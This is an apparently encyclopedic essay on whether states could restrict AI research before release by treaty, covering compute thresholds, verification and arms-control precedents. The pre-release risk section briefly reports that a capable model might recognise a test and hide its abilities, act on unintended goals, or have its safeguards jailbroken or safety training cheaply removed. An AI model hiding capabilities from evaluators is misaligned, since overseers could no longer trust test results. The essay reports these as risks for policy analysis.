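# Regulating AI research by treaty before a model exists

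## What happens before an AI model is released

A treaty on AI research would be an agreement between states to limit, or at least monitor, the work that produces AI models. Most existing AI law applies later, when a company sells a system, releases it or puts it to use. A research treaty would have to cover pre-release activity, which runs from a researcher's first idea, through experiments and training, to the period when only the developer can use the finished model. Researchers have drafted rules for this activity and governments have started to discuss its risks, but states have yet to agree on any limits.

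### Models, weights and compute

The models in question are general-purpose, meaning that a single model can write text, program, analyse images and operate a computer. Developers build a neural network, a large mesh of simple processing units, and feed it examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Whenever the output is wrong, an automatic procedure slightly changes the strengths of the connections between the units. Those strengths are numbers called weights, and a leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone with a copy of the files that store them and enough chips can run it.

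Training is the computation that sets a model's weights from data, and a training run is one complete instance of it. Inference is running an existing model, for instance to answer a question. Both use compute (processing power) and can run on the same specialised chips, so a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or serving customers with an existing one.

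Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip, because newer and older chips differ greatly in speed. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP, and sixteen would take about 500 years. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The law blog Inside Privacy gives the figure in its summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

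Models improve through more compute, more or better data, and better algorithms, which are the methods developers use to turn compute and data into a capable model. Algorithmic progress gives the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that it cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The estimate appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

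Governments can control some of these inputs more easily than others. Chips are relatively easy to control because they are expensive physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Data is harder because much of it comes from the public internet and models now generate some of it. Algorithms are hard to control because they spread through papers, conversations and people who change jobs. The size of the initial training run has also become a weaker guide to a model's abilities because, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinement after that training and from extra computation when the model is used.

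### One imagined model in five stages

The *International AI Safety Report* divides development by task into six often overlapping steps, from collecting data to updating the model after deployment. For a treaty, it is more useful to ask what exists at each point and who could find out about it. Suppose a large company plans to build a new model.

The process starts with a researcher who thinks that a change to the training procedure would save compute. She tests it on small networks, using a few chips for a few days. At this stage there is only an idea, some code and several toy models with no practical use. Perhaps five colleagues know about the work. Outsiders cannot observe any of it unless she publishes, and then everyone has the method at once. A university group could do the same work. Scher and colleagues put the cost of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and by the arithmetic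 above, those chips would perform 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks.

The idea works, so the company moves to larger experiments. A team tests the idea on networks of several sizes, because a trick that helps a small network may do nothing for a big one. The team also combines the idea with other changes. These experiments produce a recipe for the full model, along with some mid-sized models that may be useful in themselves. The research group knows the recipe, and the managers who allocate the chips know that it exists. Outsiders see only hints, such as job advertisements for a new specialism, a well-known researcher's move, or a group that stops publishing on a subject. Chip purchases and power use reveal little, since the experiments run on machines that the company already has. People may be a better clue, because Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have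 the skills to contribute to research at this level.

The main training run comes next. Its first part, pre-training, uses an immense body of text, images and audio to produce a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the base model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Developers alternate between post-training and tests until the results satisfy them. The company saves copies of the weights during the run, so a usable model may exist well before it ends. Many employees know about the run, while the chip supplier, the data-centre operator and the electricity company each know about part of it.

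Training leaves more physical traces than any other stage. A determined observer can detect chip orders, construction work and power consumption, and Scher and colleagues propose combining this evidence with whistleblower reports and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected site) to locate chips. But these traces show only that a large data centre exists and is busy, not what it is computing. Developers are also learning to spread training over several sites, which makes a leading model less dependent on any one enormous data centre.

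The company may then keep the finished model in-house for a while. During this stage, called internal deployment, staff use the model to write code, run experiments and prepare its successor. The weights are now complete, along with any dangerous abilities they carry, but outsiders may again observe nothing. The *International AI Safety Report* says the public and policymakers know particularly little about such models. In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and outsiders knew because the company chose to tell them.

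Companies already use models to build models on a large scale. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports a letter of 29 November 2026 to the prime minister from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. According to the letter, OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If humans came to do little or none of the work, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. That would also leave fewer people who know what is going on in the early stages and might tell an inspector.

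Release makes the model's existence public. The company either keeps the weights and offers access through a website or programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Outsiders can then test the model, although the training data and methods often stay secret. Visibility is close to nil at the idea stage, rises during the main training run, drops during internal use and rises again at release. This is a large part of why Scher and colleagues apply their main limit to the training run, which needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

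### The case for acting before release

Much of the danger from a powerful model may already exist before its release. Thieves can copy the weights while the company is still testing them. Employees can misuse the model, and the model itself may act on goals that its developers did not intend. If the model depends on a new method, its developers will still know that method even if a government orders the weights deleted. The evaluation group METR described the dangers of theft and internal use in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Testing before release suits cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the consumer, but mere possession of a powerful model can endanger the public. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use. A company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing a model from the public, but after it stops training, it still holds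 weights that could be stolen.

In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, argues that testing before release is necessary but not enough. Tests can miss problems. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, for example. A model that passes can also be modified later, and removing its safety training can cost as little as $200. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. A company may also learn that a model is dangerous only from its own internal tests, when the model already exists and can leak. Competition makes these problems worse. Janků cites the fatal Uber crash of 2018, before which engineers had disabled a self-driving car's emergency brake for fear that it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. Finally, models that keep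 learning in use would come to differ from the version that testers examined. Janků wants states to define which systems are too risky to develop, require safety guarantees before development begins, and ease competitive pressure through international arrangements such as joint development.

Two of these arguments, that safeguards can fail after launch and that models can keep learning, support continued supervision after release at least as much as they support rules before development. The argument from theft and leaks bears most directly on when rules should apply. Janků's example is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which fits imperfectly because Meta had already given the weights to approved researchers outside the company. The argument does not depend on this example, since a file on a company's servers can be stolen whether or not the company ever meant to share it.

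A regulator who acts before a model exists has to judge it by forecast. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may prove useless or harmful, while late action leaves societies exposed. People who agree about the danger respond to this dilemma differently. METR asks for earlier tests, better forecasts, tighter security for model weights and more disclosure about unreleased models, all of which leave companies free to train. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above a low threshold because nobody knows what scale produces dangerous abilities. They also point out that once someone has built a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments have to control inference too, which requires more invasive measures.

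### The parts of a restrictive treaty

Arms control is the obvious precedent, and it can apply at any point from research to use. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, describes agreements that apply at different stages. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep the underlying technology from spreading, and the ban on landmines forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. Other agreements limit how many weapons a state may have or govern their use in war.

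A treaty that restricts any stage of AI development needs an obligation, a definition of what the obligation covers, a way to check compliance, and a consequence for breach. The MIRI draft has all four. It would mainly oblige states to carry out no training run above 10^24 FLOP, and to seek approval and accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It defines the covered runs by compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. To give each party justified confidence that the others are complying (verification), states would locate the world's AI chips and allow no group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Consequences would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to action to disrupt a forbidden project. Because treaties bind states, each party would also have to impose the limits on its own companies and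 universities through domestic law.

A weakness in any one part of a treaty can undo the others. CNAS finds that clear and simple limits last longer than ambiguous ones. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held partly because it is narrow and still lets armies use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities broke down because states found they could not fight within them. Checking compliance also carries a risk, because the openness that reassures a rival may expose a weakness.

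The MIRI draft contains a second obligation, to refrain from research that advances towards superintelligence. This is much harder to define than a limit on FLOP, which an inspector can count, because two experts may honestly disagree about whether a given experiment advances towards superintelligence. The consequence for a violation also has to arrive within the breakout time, the interval between a state's decision to break a limit and its possession of the prohibited thing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the worry that their draft makes this interval too short because it lets existing chips remain in use.

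### The position in December 2026

No treaty in force restricts AI research itself. The nearest candidate is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty to ensure that the use of AI systems is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe dates to 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then a three-month wait before it enters into force.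 Even if the remaining ratifications had come in the last days of October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

The convention would change little for research even if it entered into force. When it ratified the convention, the EU declared that it would apply it to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems. The convention also exempts most research, as the EU's own AI Act does.

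In September 2026 the United States and China set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue is less ambitious than its name suggests, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes official texts from both governments, which provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither government has announced a limit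 on training or research.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. None of them limits training or research, although the danger Burnham named, AI systems that build themselves without human control, would arise in work done before release.

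## Why research is harder to restrict by treaty than weapons or products

AI research is harder to restrict by treaty than weapons or products because enforcers would often have no object to examine and no applicant who needs their permission. Arms inspectors can count missiles, and product regulators can test what a company wants to sell and keep it off the market if it fails. The same research may also serve both permitted and prohibited ends, its results are hard to foresee, inspecting it exposes secrets, and a state that stops may never recover its lead.

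### Five sources of difficulty

A treaty on research would have to restrict knowledge and activity, which are much harder to locate than weapons. The improved training procedure in the earlier example might be only a few pages of code, and the researcher could send them to a colleague abroad and keep her own copy. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that many people can write the algorithms behind leading models. In the United States, rules on software may also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Inspection can also reduce the value of what is inspected. A cyber weapon loses most of its value once a rival knows about it, whereas artillery shells are as useful after an inspector has counted them as before. An unpublished training method has a similar weakness to the cyber weapon, because an inspector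 who understands it can take that knowledge home.

The second difficulty is that the same research can be used to develop medicines or weapons. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far deadlier. A ban on their methods would also have hindered the search for medicines. General-purpose models make the problem worse. A technique that helps a model plan over many steps may make it better at programming, laboratory work and hacking, and the experiment that tests the technique looks the same whichever use the researchers intend.

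Negotiators also have to decide what to prohibit before they know what the research will yield. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, he wrote, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. For example, an early AI treaty that limited only training would have missed the recent shift towards using extra computation when a model is in use. The dilemma is most severe for research because it comes first, when people know least about what will result.

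To find out whether a laboratory is doing prohibited research, inspectors would need to see its code, results and plans, the information its competitors most want. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) report in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the United States rejected one proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. Inspection could also expose military secrets. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so records of its use could show a rival how quickly the state can mobilise compute and where its bottlenecks are.

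Finally, a state that stops may fall behind for good. AI can greatly amplify a state's power, which is the starting point of *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). Emery-Xu and colleagues add that technological insights from AI may build on one another, in which case a state could lose a long lead through a short pause. Companies face the same problem. Anthropic, a leading developer, has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The leader has the least reason to join, so Emery-Xu and colleagues expect limits to be easiest to agree on while no state is far ahead and each still fears it might lose. Leaders can also misjudge how long an advantage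 will last, as President Truman did when he insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb.

### The conflict between transparency and security

Political scientists have studied the fourth difficulty, the exposure of secrets, more closely than the others. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree to limit arms because the access needed to prove compliance would also reveal other information. This would explain why rivals keep arming when they could often negotiate the same balance of power and save money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, which they consider incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access.

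Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. Let τ be the probability that the monitor detects an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded. Spies and satellites provide some value of τ by themselves, and inspectors can raise it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** τ must reach a minimum, τ_min, at which secret arming no longer pays.
- **Security.** τ must not exceed a maximum, τ_max, above which the monitor learns so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal.

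If the two states can reach τ_min with spies and satellites alone, they can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspections. Otherwise they need an open deal, which is possible only if τ_min is no higher than τ_max. When it is higher, every level of access is either too low to reassure one side or too high to be safe for the other. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

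Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman picked the periods for their variety, so the cases are better evidence that the conflict can block agreement than of how often it does.

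The model also helps explain why some activities are harder to monitor than others. Inspection has to be more intrusive when the restricted activity is small, quick, possible at many sites or similar to something civilian. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. Making fissile material (the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb) takes a few large, slow plants. Turning that material into a weapon is a small job that could be done at many military bases, disguised as conventional explosives testing, so a ban on it would need much more intrusive checks. A large training run is like producing fissile material, since it occupies a big site and uses a lot of power for weeks, while research on algorithms is more like turning the material into a weapon.

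Coe and Vaynman assume that everybody knows at once when arming succeeds, which makes their model too optimistic for AI. If cheating succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and the monitor catches a failed attempt with probability τ, then cheating is exposed with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). With λ at 40 percent and τ at 60 percent, that is 76 percent. But a company can keep a successful algorithm secret, along with the AI model trained with it. Success then no longer exposes the cheating, and if the monitor is no better at spotting success than failure, the probability falls to 60 percent.

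### An illustration: how much detection deters cheating?

Suppose a state gains b if it cheats undetected and loses c if it is caught, and that the probability of detection is p. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)b − pc, which is zero or negative once p is at least b/(b + c). If b is 3 and c is 1, to use invented numbers, the probability of detection must be at least 75 percent to remove the expected gain.

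Satellites may be able to detect missiles in fixed silos without an inspector entering the country. If satellites photograph 95 percent of the places where a silo could be, and analysts recognise a new silo 90 percent of the time, the chance of detection is about 86 percent.

A prohibited research project might have a dozen staff in an existing office, using chips that the company already uses for other things. Satellites are nearly useless for finding it. If an inspector who visits the laboratory, interviews the staff and reads the code recognises the violation half the time, one visit to every laboratory in the country gives a 50 percent chance of detection. A second full round raises it to 75 percent if the two visits are independent. That assumption is generous, since a cover story that fooled one inspector may well fool the next. If inspectors can reach only a random half of the laboratories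 in each round, they need five rounds to reach 75 percent. They have to find the project before it succeeds, and their visits also show foreigners the work of laboratories that have done nothing wrong.

The gain from successful cheating (b) and the punishment (c) matter as much as the probability of detection (p). If an irrecoverable lead raises b from 3 to 9, the required probability rises to 90 percent. Harsher punishment lowers it, and with b at 3 and c at 9, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough. But harsher punishment deters only if the threat is credible, and a state whose secret project has given it a decisive advantage may be hard to punish.

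Both this calculation and the Coe and Vaynman model leave out false accusations. Inspectors seldom mistake an empty field for a missile silo, but honest experts can disagree about whether a treaty prohibits an experiment. If inspectors flagged one in ten of 1,000 compliant laboratories, each round of inspections would produce about 100 disputes.

Governments disagree about how much risk they can accept, so no formula can settle how much detection is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The difference was political, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley expects AI to make such disputes worse. A state that fears spying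 restricts what monitors may see. Opponents of the treaty can then point to the gaps and demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology may not solve this problem, because the AI that detects a forbidden training run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from records that look harmless.

### Telling military from civilian work

Daley also draws on a model by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that divides the problem into distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. A treaty needs more monitoring when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that monitoring can do more damage when the technology is widely used.

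Long-range missiles in silos suit arms control well because they are distinctive and have few uses. Warships are widely used, which makes inspectors unwelcome, but inspection is also less necessary because warships are distinctive. Nuclear technology is harder to distinguish, since a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But it is not widely used, so countries have been able to accept close inspection of a nuclear plant without revealing much about the rest of their forces. Arms control has fared worst with cyber weapons and modern biotechnology, which are both hard to distinguish and widely used. In Daley's example, a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological agents.

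AI research belongs with this last group. Military and civilian models can share the same methods and much of the same code, and an inspector could learn about the many other activities that use AI. Large clusters of chips are better suited to a treaty. Daley places them between missiles and biotechnology because they are visible industrial sites but have many uses.

Technologies can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 American negotiators wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used similar rockets at both, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in silos that looked nothing like launch pads, and the United States dropped the demand. States could try something similar by moving sensitive AI work to dedicated sites, but they would still need a way to know that nobody was doing it elsewhere.

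### Have major powers ever given up a technology they could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers accepted verifiable limits on developing a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Smaller states have accepted such limits, notably by renouncing nuclear weapons, but they could rely on larger states for protection, which major powers cannot do.

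Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss three apparent exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that might harm the user's own side and added little to a nuclear arsenal. Its parties accepted it without verification because they did not regard violations as a critical threat, and the Soviet Union violated it. The Outer Space Treaty restricted the deployment of weapons that few people thought useful, but did not restrict their development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

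The account of biological weapons is only half convincing. If nuclear weapons were a good substitute, it is hard to see why the Soviet Union, which had thousands of them, ran a secret biological programme until defectors exposed it. The programme does support the broader claim, since the Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain one of the two superpowers. The judgement on missile defence relies on hindsight, because the governments that signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 could not be sure how the technology would develop.

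Chemical weapons are a stronger counterexample. The convention that bans them covers development as well as use, and Wasil and colleagues describe inspections that a member state cannot refuse, with as little as twelve hours' notice. The weapons also have military value. CNAS points out that even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which slows troops and worsens their aim. Still, explosives can do most of what gas does for an army. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also removed effective weapons under close inspection, but it covered only missiles launched from the ground, and both superpowers kept others at sea and on aircraft.

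The claim that states give up powerful technologies only when they have substitutes still holds, but it is weaker than it first appears. Historians can nearly always name a substitute after a state has given something up, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. Very few technologies have been both powerful and irreplaceable, with nuclear weapons the clearest case, so the lack of a precedent for giving one up partly reflects how rarely the situation has come up.

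Whether states would accept a treaty restricting AI research depends largely on what it leaves available to them. General AI research has no obvious substitute. A narrower ban on work towards superintelligence, like the one in the MIRI draft, would let states keep using existing models, much as the ban on blinding lasers lets armies keep dazzlers. A government that thinks existing models are good enough could accept that, but one that expects superintelligence to decide the contest between great powers probably could not.

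### An international monopoly instead of inspection

If major powers will not accept limits on one another's development, they might hand the dangerous part to a common body. Emery-Xu and colleagues trace this idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for controlling atomic energy. Its unanimous conclusion was that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. The report predicted that attempts to separate acceptable from unacceptable nuclear work would end in disputes that would ruin the arrangement, so it proposed international control of uranium and thorium, starting at the mine.

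An AI equivalent would control the supply of advanced chips and develop the most capable models itself, for the benefit of all members. Inspection would then be easier, because inspectors would need to know only whether anyone else had enough chips to compete, not what each project was for. If the advantages of scale keep growing, the body's head start might also discourage rivals.

The 1946 plan failed, and its successor would face serious objections. A state or group of states might capture the body and shut others out, and poorer countries would hesitate to trust it. To guard against such risks, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that training runs could require digital keys held by several governments, or that the body could put its data centres where any major power could destroy them. The monopoly would also restrict research less than training, because controlling chips leaves people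 free to work on algorithms that need fewer of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or a regime modelled on nuclear non-proliferation is the most feasible.

### The case for acting early

Optimists start from the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change before it has settled. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) call for restraint before AI becomes part of nuclear planning and biological infrastructure. In April 2026 their institution, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, held a conference at Asilomar in California for more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies. The organisers later published seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a duty on developers to help anticipate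 risks. A second conference is due in April 2027.

Shaw and colleagues largely agree with the pessimists. They accept that AI is a poor fit for treaties on things that states can define and count, and they cite Vaynman and Volpe on why formal agreements may be contentious. They propose starting with shared expectations among companies, governments and weapons experts. This makes agreement easier, but their principles cover nuclear and biological dangers and do not limit AI research in general.

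Scientists have sometimes restrained their own research. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. A strict moratorium on work with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) preceded the 1975 Asilomar conference. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress that the moratorium was temporary from the start and that the conference allowed the work to resume under safety rules. They doubt that professional pressure could hold back research that promised a state great power or a company great wealth.

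Egel and Vaynman, writing in War on the Rocks in 2021, found that states have reached arms agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, which is somewhat encouraging for a treaty on AI research. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in a book excerpt that AI Frontiers published in October 2026 that states could stop the race to build human-level AI, but that business interests stand in the way. Private companies do most of the leading research. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as an opportunity because companies have to obey national law in a way that states do not. They expect governments to take a larger role as the technology grows more powerful, which would close the opportunity.

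The Coe and Vaynman model provides the most specific grounds for optimism. If states find inspection unacceptable because it exposes secrets, then methods that reveal little beyond compliance would widen the range of possible deals. Daley calls this property "filterability" and wants the inspected state to be able to check what monitors collected and kept. Cryptography might help with records of chip use, though nobody has shown that it would withstand a determined state. Research is harder to inspect this way, because the evidence of a violation may be the secret itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, from whistleblowers to reviews of training code, and notes that some are not ready for use.

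Daley proposes that rivals start testing such methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for nuclear tests and developed much of the verification system that the test-ban treaty later adopted, but it took them two decades. A similar effort for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles, and it would help only governments that already saw some advantage in mutual restraint.

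## Where earlier treaties set the limit between research and development

Arms treaties that apply before production usually forbid states to "develop" a weapon, and very few mention research. For AI, the distinction between research and development could determine how much of the work a treaty covers. A researcher's idea and her experiments on small networks are research in the ordinary sense, while the main training run looks more like development. CNAS defines arms control to include limits on research, but does not list research bans among the types of agreement it describes.

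Each treaty's drafters had to choose the stage at which its limits would begin and a way to tell when an activity had reached that stage. Their tests have included the purpose and location of the work, the weight of material involved and whether an explosion occurred. A few clauses apply earlier, to computer models and early studies.

### Biological weapons: a test of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 covers germs, toxins and the means of delivering them. In Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The list does not include research. Britain's draft of July 1969 would also have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but the text that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted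 in 1971 omitted that ban.

Under a test of purpose, laboratories can still grow anthrax to develop a vaccine, and the ban covers agents that nobody had discovered in 1972. But outsiders cannot see a laboratory's purpose. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, recalls that early efforts at control even considered restrictions on breweries. He also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which satellite images and soil samples had wrongly seemed to link to weapons.

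The convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation can consult the other party or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. According to the U.S. State Department's history of the convention, France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. The United States needed inspections less than usual because President Nixon had renounced biological warfare in 1969 and confined the American programme to defensive research.

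The Soviet Union joined the convention and expanded its weapons programme at the same time. From about 1973, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, who went to the United States in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the convention's failure to detect the programme to its lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports.

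Adding "research" to Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention would not have stopped the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which was already breaking the ban on production. A wider ban might have made the convention harder to apply, because law-abiding states are already unsure what its test of purpose allows. The New York Times reported in September 2001 that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials called the project defensive, but the convention also forbids weapons designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, and some officials had doubted that the project was legal. An AI laboratory that trained a dangerous model to study its dangers could also call its work defensive.

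Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to add checks. In 1986 they agreed to exchange data every year, including information on research centres. In 1991 they set up a group of experts to study verification, and a second group began work in 1995 on measures for a possible binding agreement. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001. The convention has been in force since 26 March 1975 and has no expiry date, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The UN brochure *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) puts the next review conference in 2027.

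### Missile defence: development begins in the field

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet systems for shooting down long-range missiles. Both governments expected an effective defence on one side to drive the other to build more missiles. Each could keep a small number of interceptors at fixed sites, but under Article V each agreed "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems or components that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based".

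The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, gave the Senate a definition in 1972, writing that the prohibition would begin "where field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". A breadboard model is a rough working version of a device. Scientists could therefore work on a space-based laser in the laboratory but could not take a prototype outside to test it. Smith said an important reason for choosing this point was that laboratory work is difficult to verify. He added that the Soviet delegation understood the word the same way.

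The definition suited the available means of checking. The U.S. Department of State (1972) explained to the president that each side would rely on "national technical means", such as satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal things from it, and a joint commission would discuss ambiguous cases. The rules for fixed, land-based defences were looser. Each party could develop and test these at agreed ranges, with no more than fifteen launchers in total.

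One clause, Article IX, did restrict knowledge. It barred the parties from transferring restricted systems to other countries, and they understood this to include blueprints and technical descriptions specially prepared for building them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a ban on sending a training recipe abroad. Article IX was relatively easy to accept because neither superpower much wanted to share its missile defences. The AI ban would probably be harder to accept because AI researchers routinely publish their work and change employers.

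#### The dispute of 1985

Smith had defined when development began, but in 1985 the Reagan administration reopened the question of which technologies the ban covered. Its Strategic Defense Initiative was studying lasers and other new weapons that might destroy missiles from space. On 6 October the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts".

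The treaty defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The administration's lawyers read these three components as a complete list, which would put space lasers outside Article V. They also relied on an agreed statement that required the parties to discuss limits if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles". They took this to imply that the parties could develop and test such systems.

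Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, finds this reading very weak. The word "currently" would be unnecessary if the list were complete, and the agreed statement uses the term "ABM systems" for the future devices. The negotiating history also favours the narrower reading. But American secrecy contributed to the ambiguity. The United States had secret laser research under way in 1971, so it ordered its negotiators to secure limits on future technologies without discussing what those technologies might be. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same problem if their own laboratories had unpublished methods that they wanted to restrict elsewhere.

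Eight days after McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz called the new reading "fully justified" but said the programme would keep to the old one. Congress then refused to fund tests that the old reading prohibited, and the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. The treaty's own procedures played little part in this restraint, which came mainly from American legislators who controlled the money and objected to a president changing the meaning of a treaty the Senate had approved.

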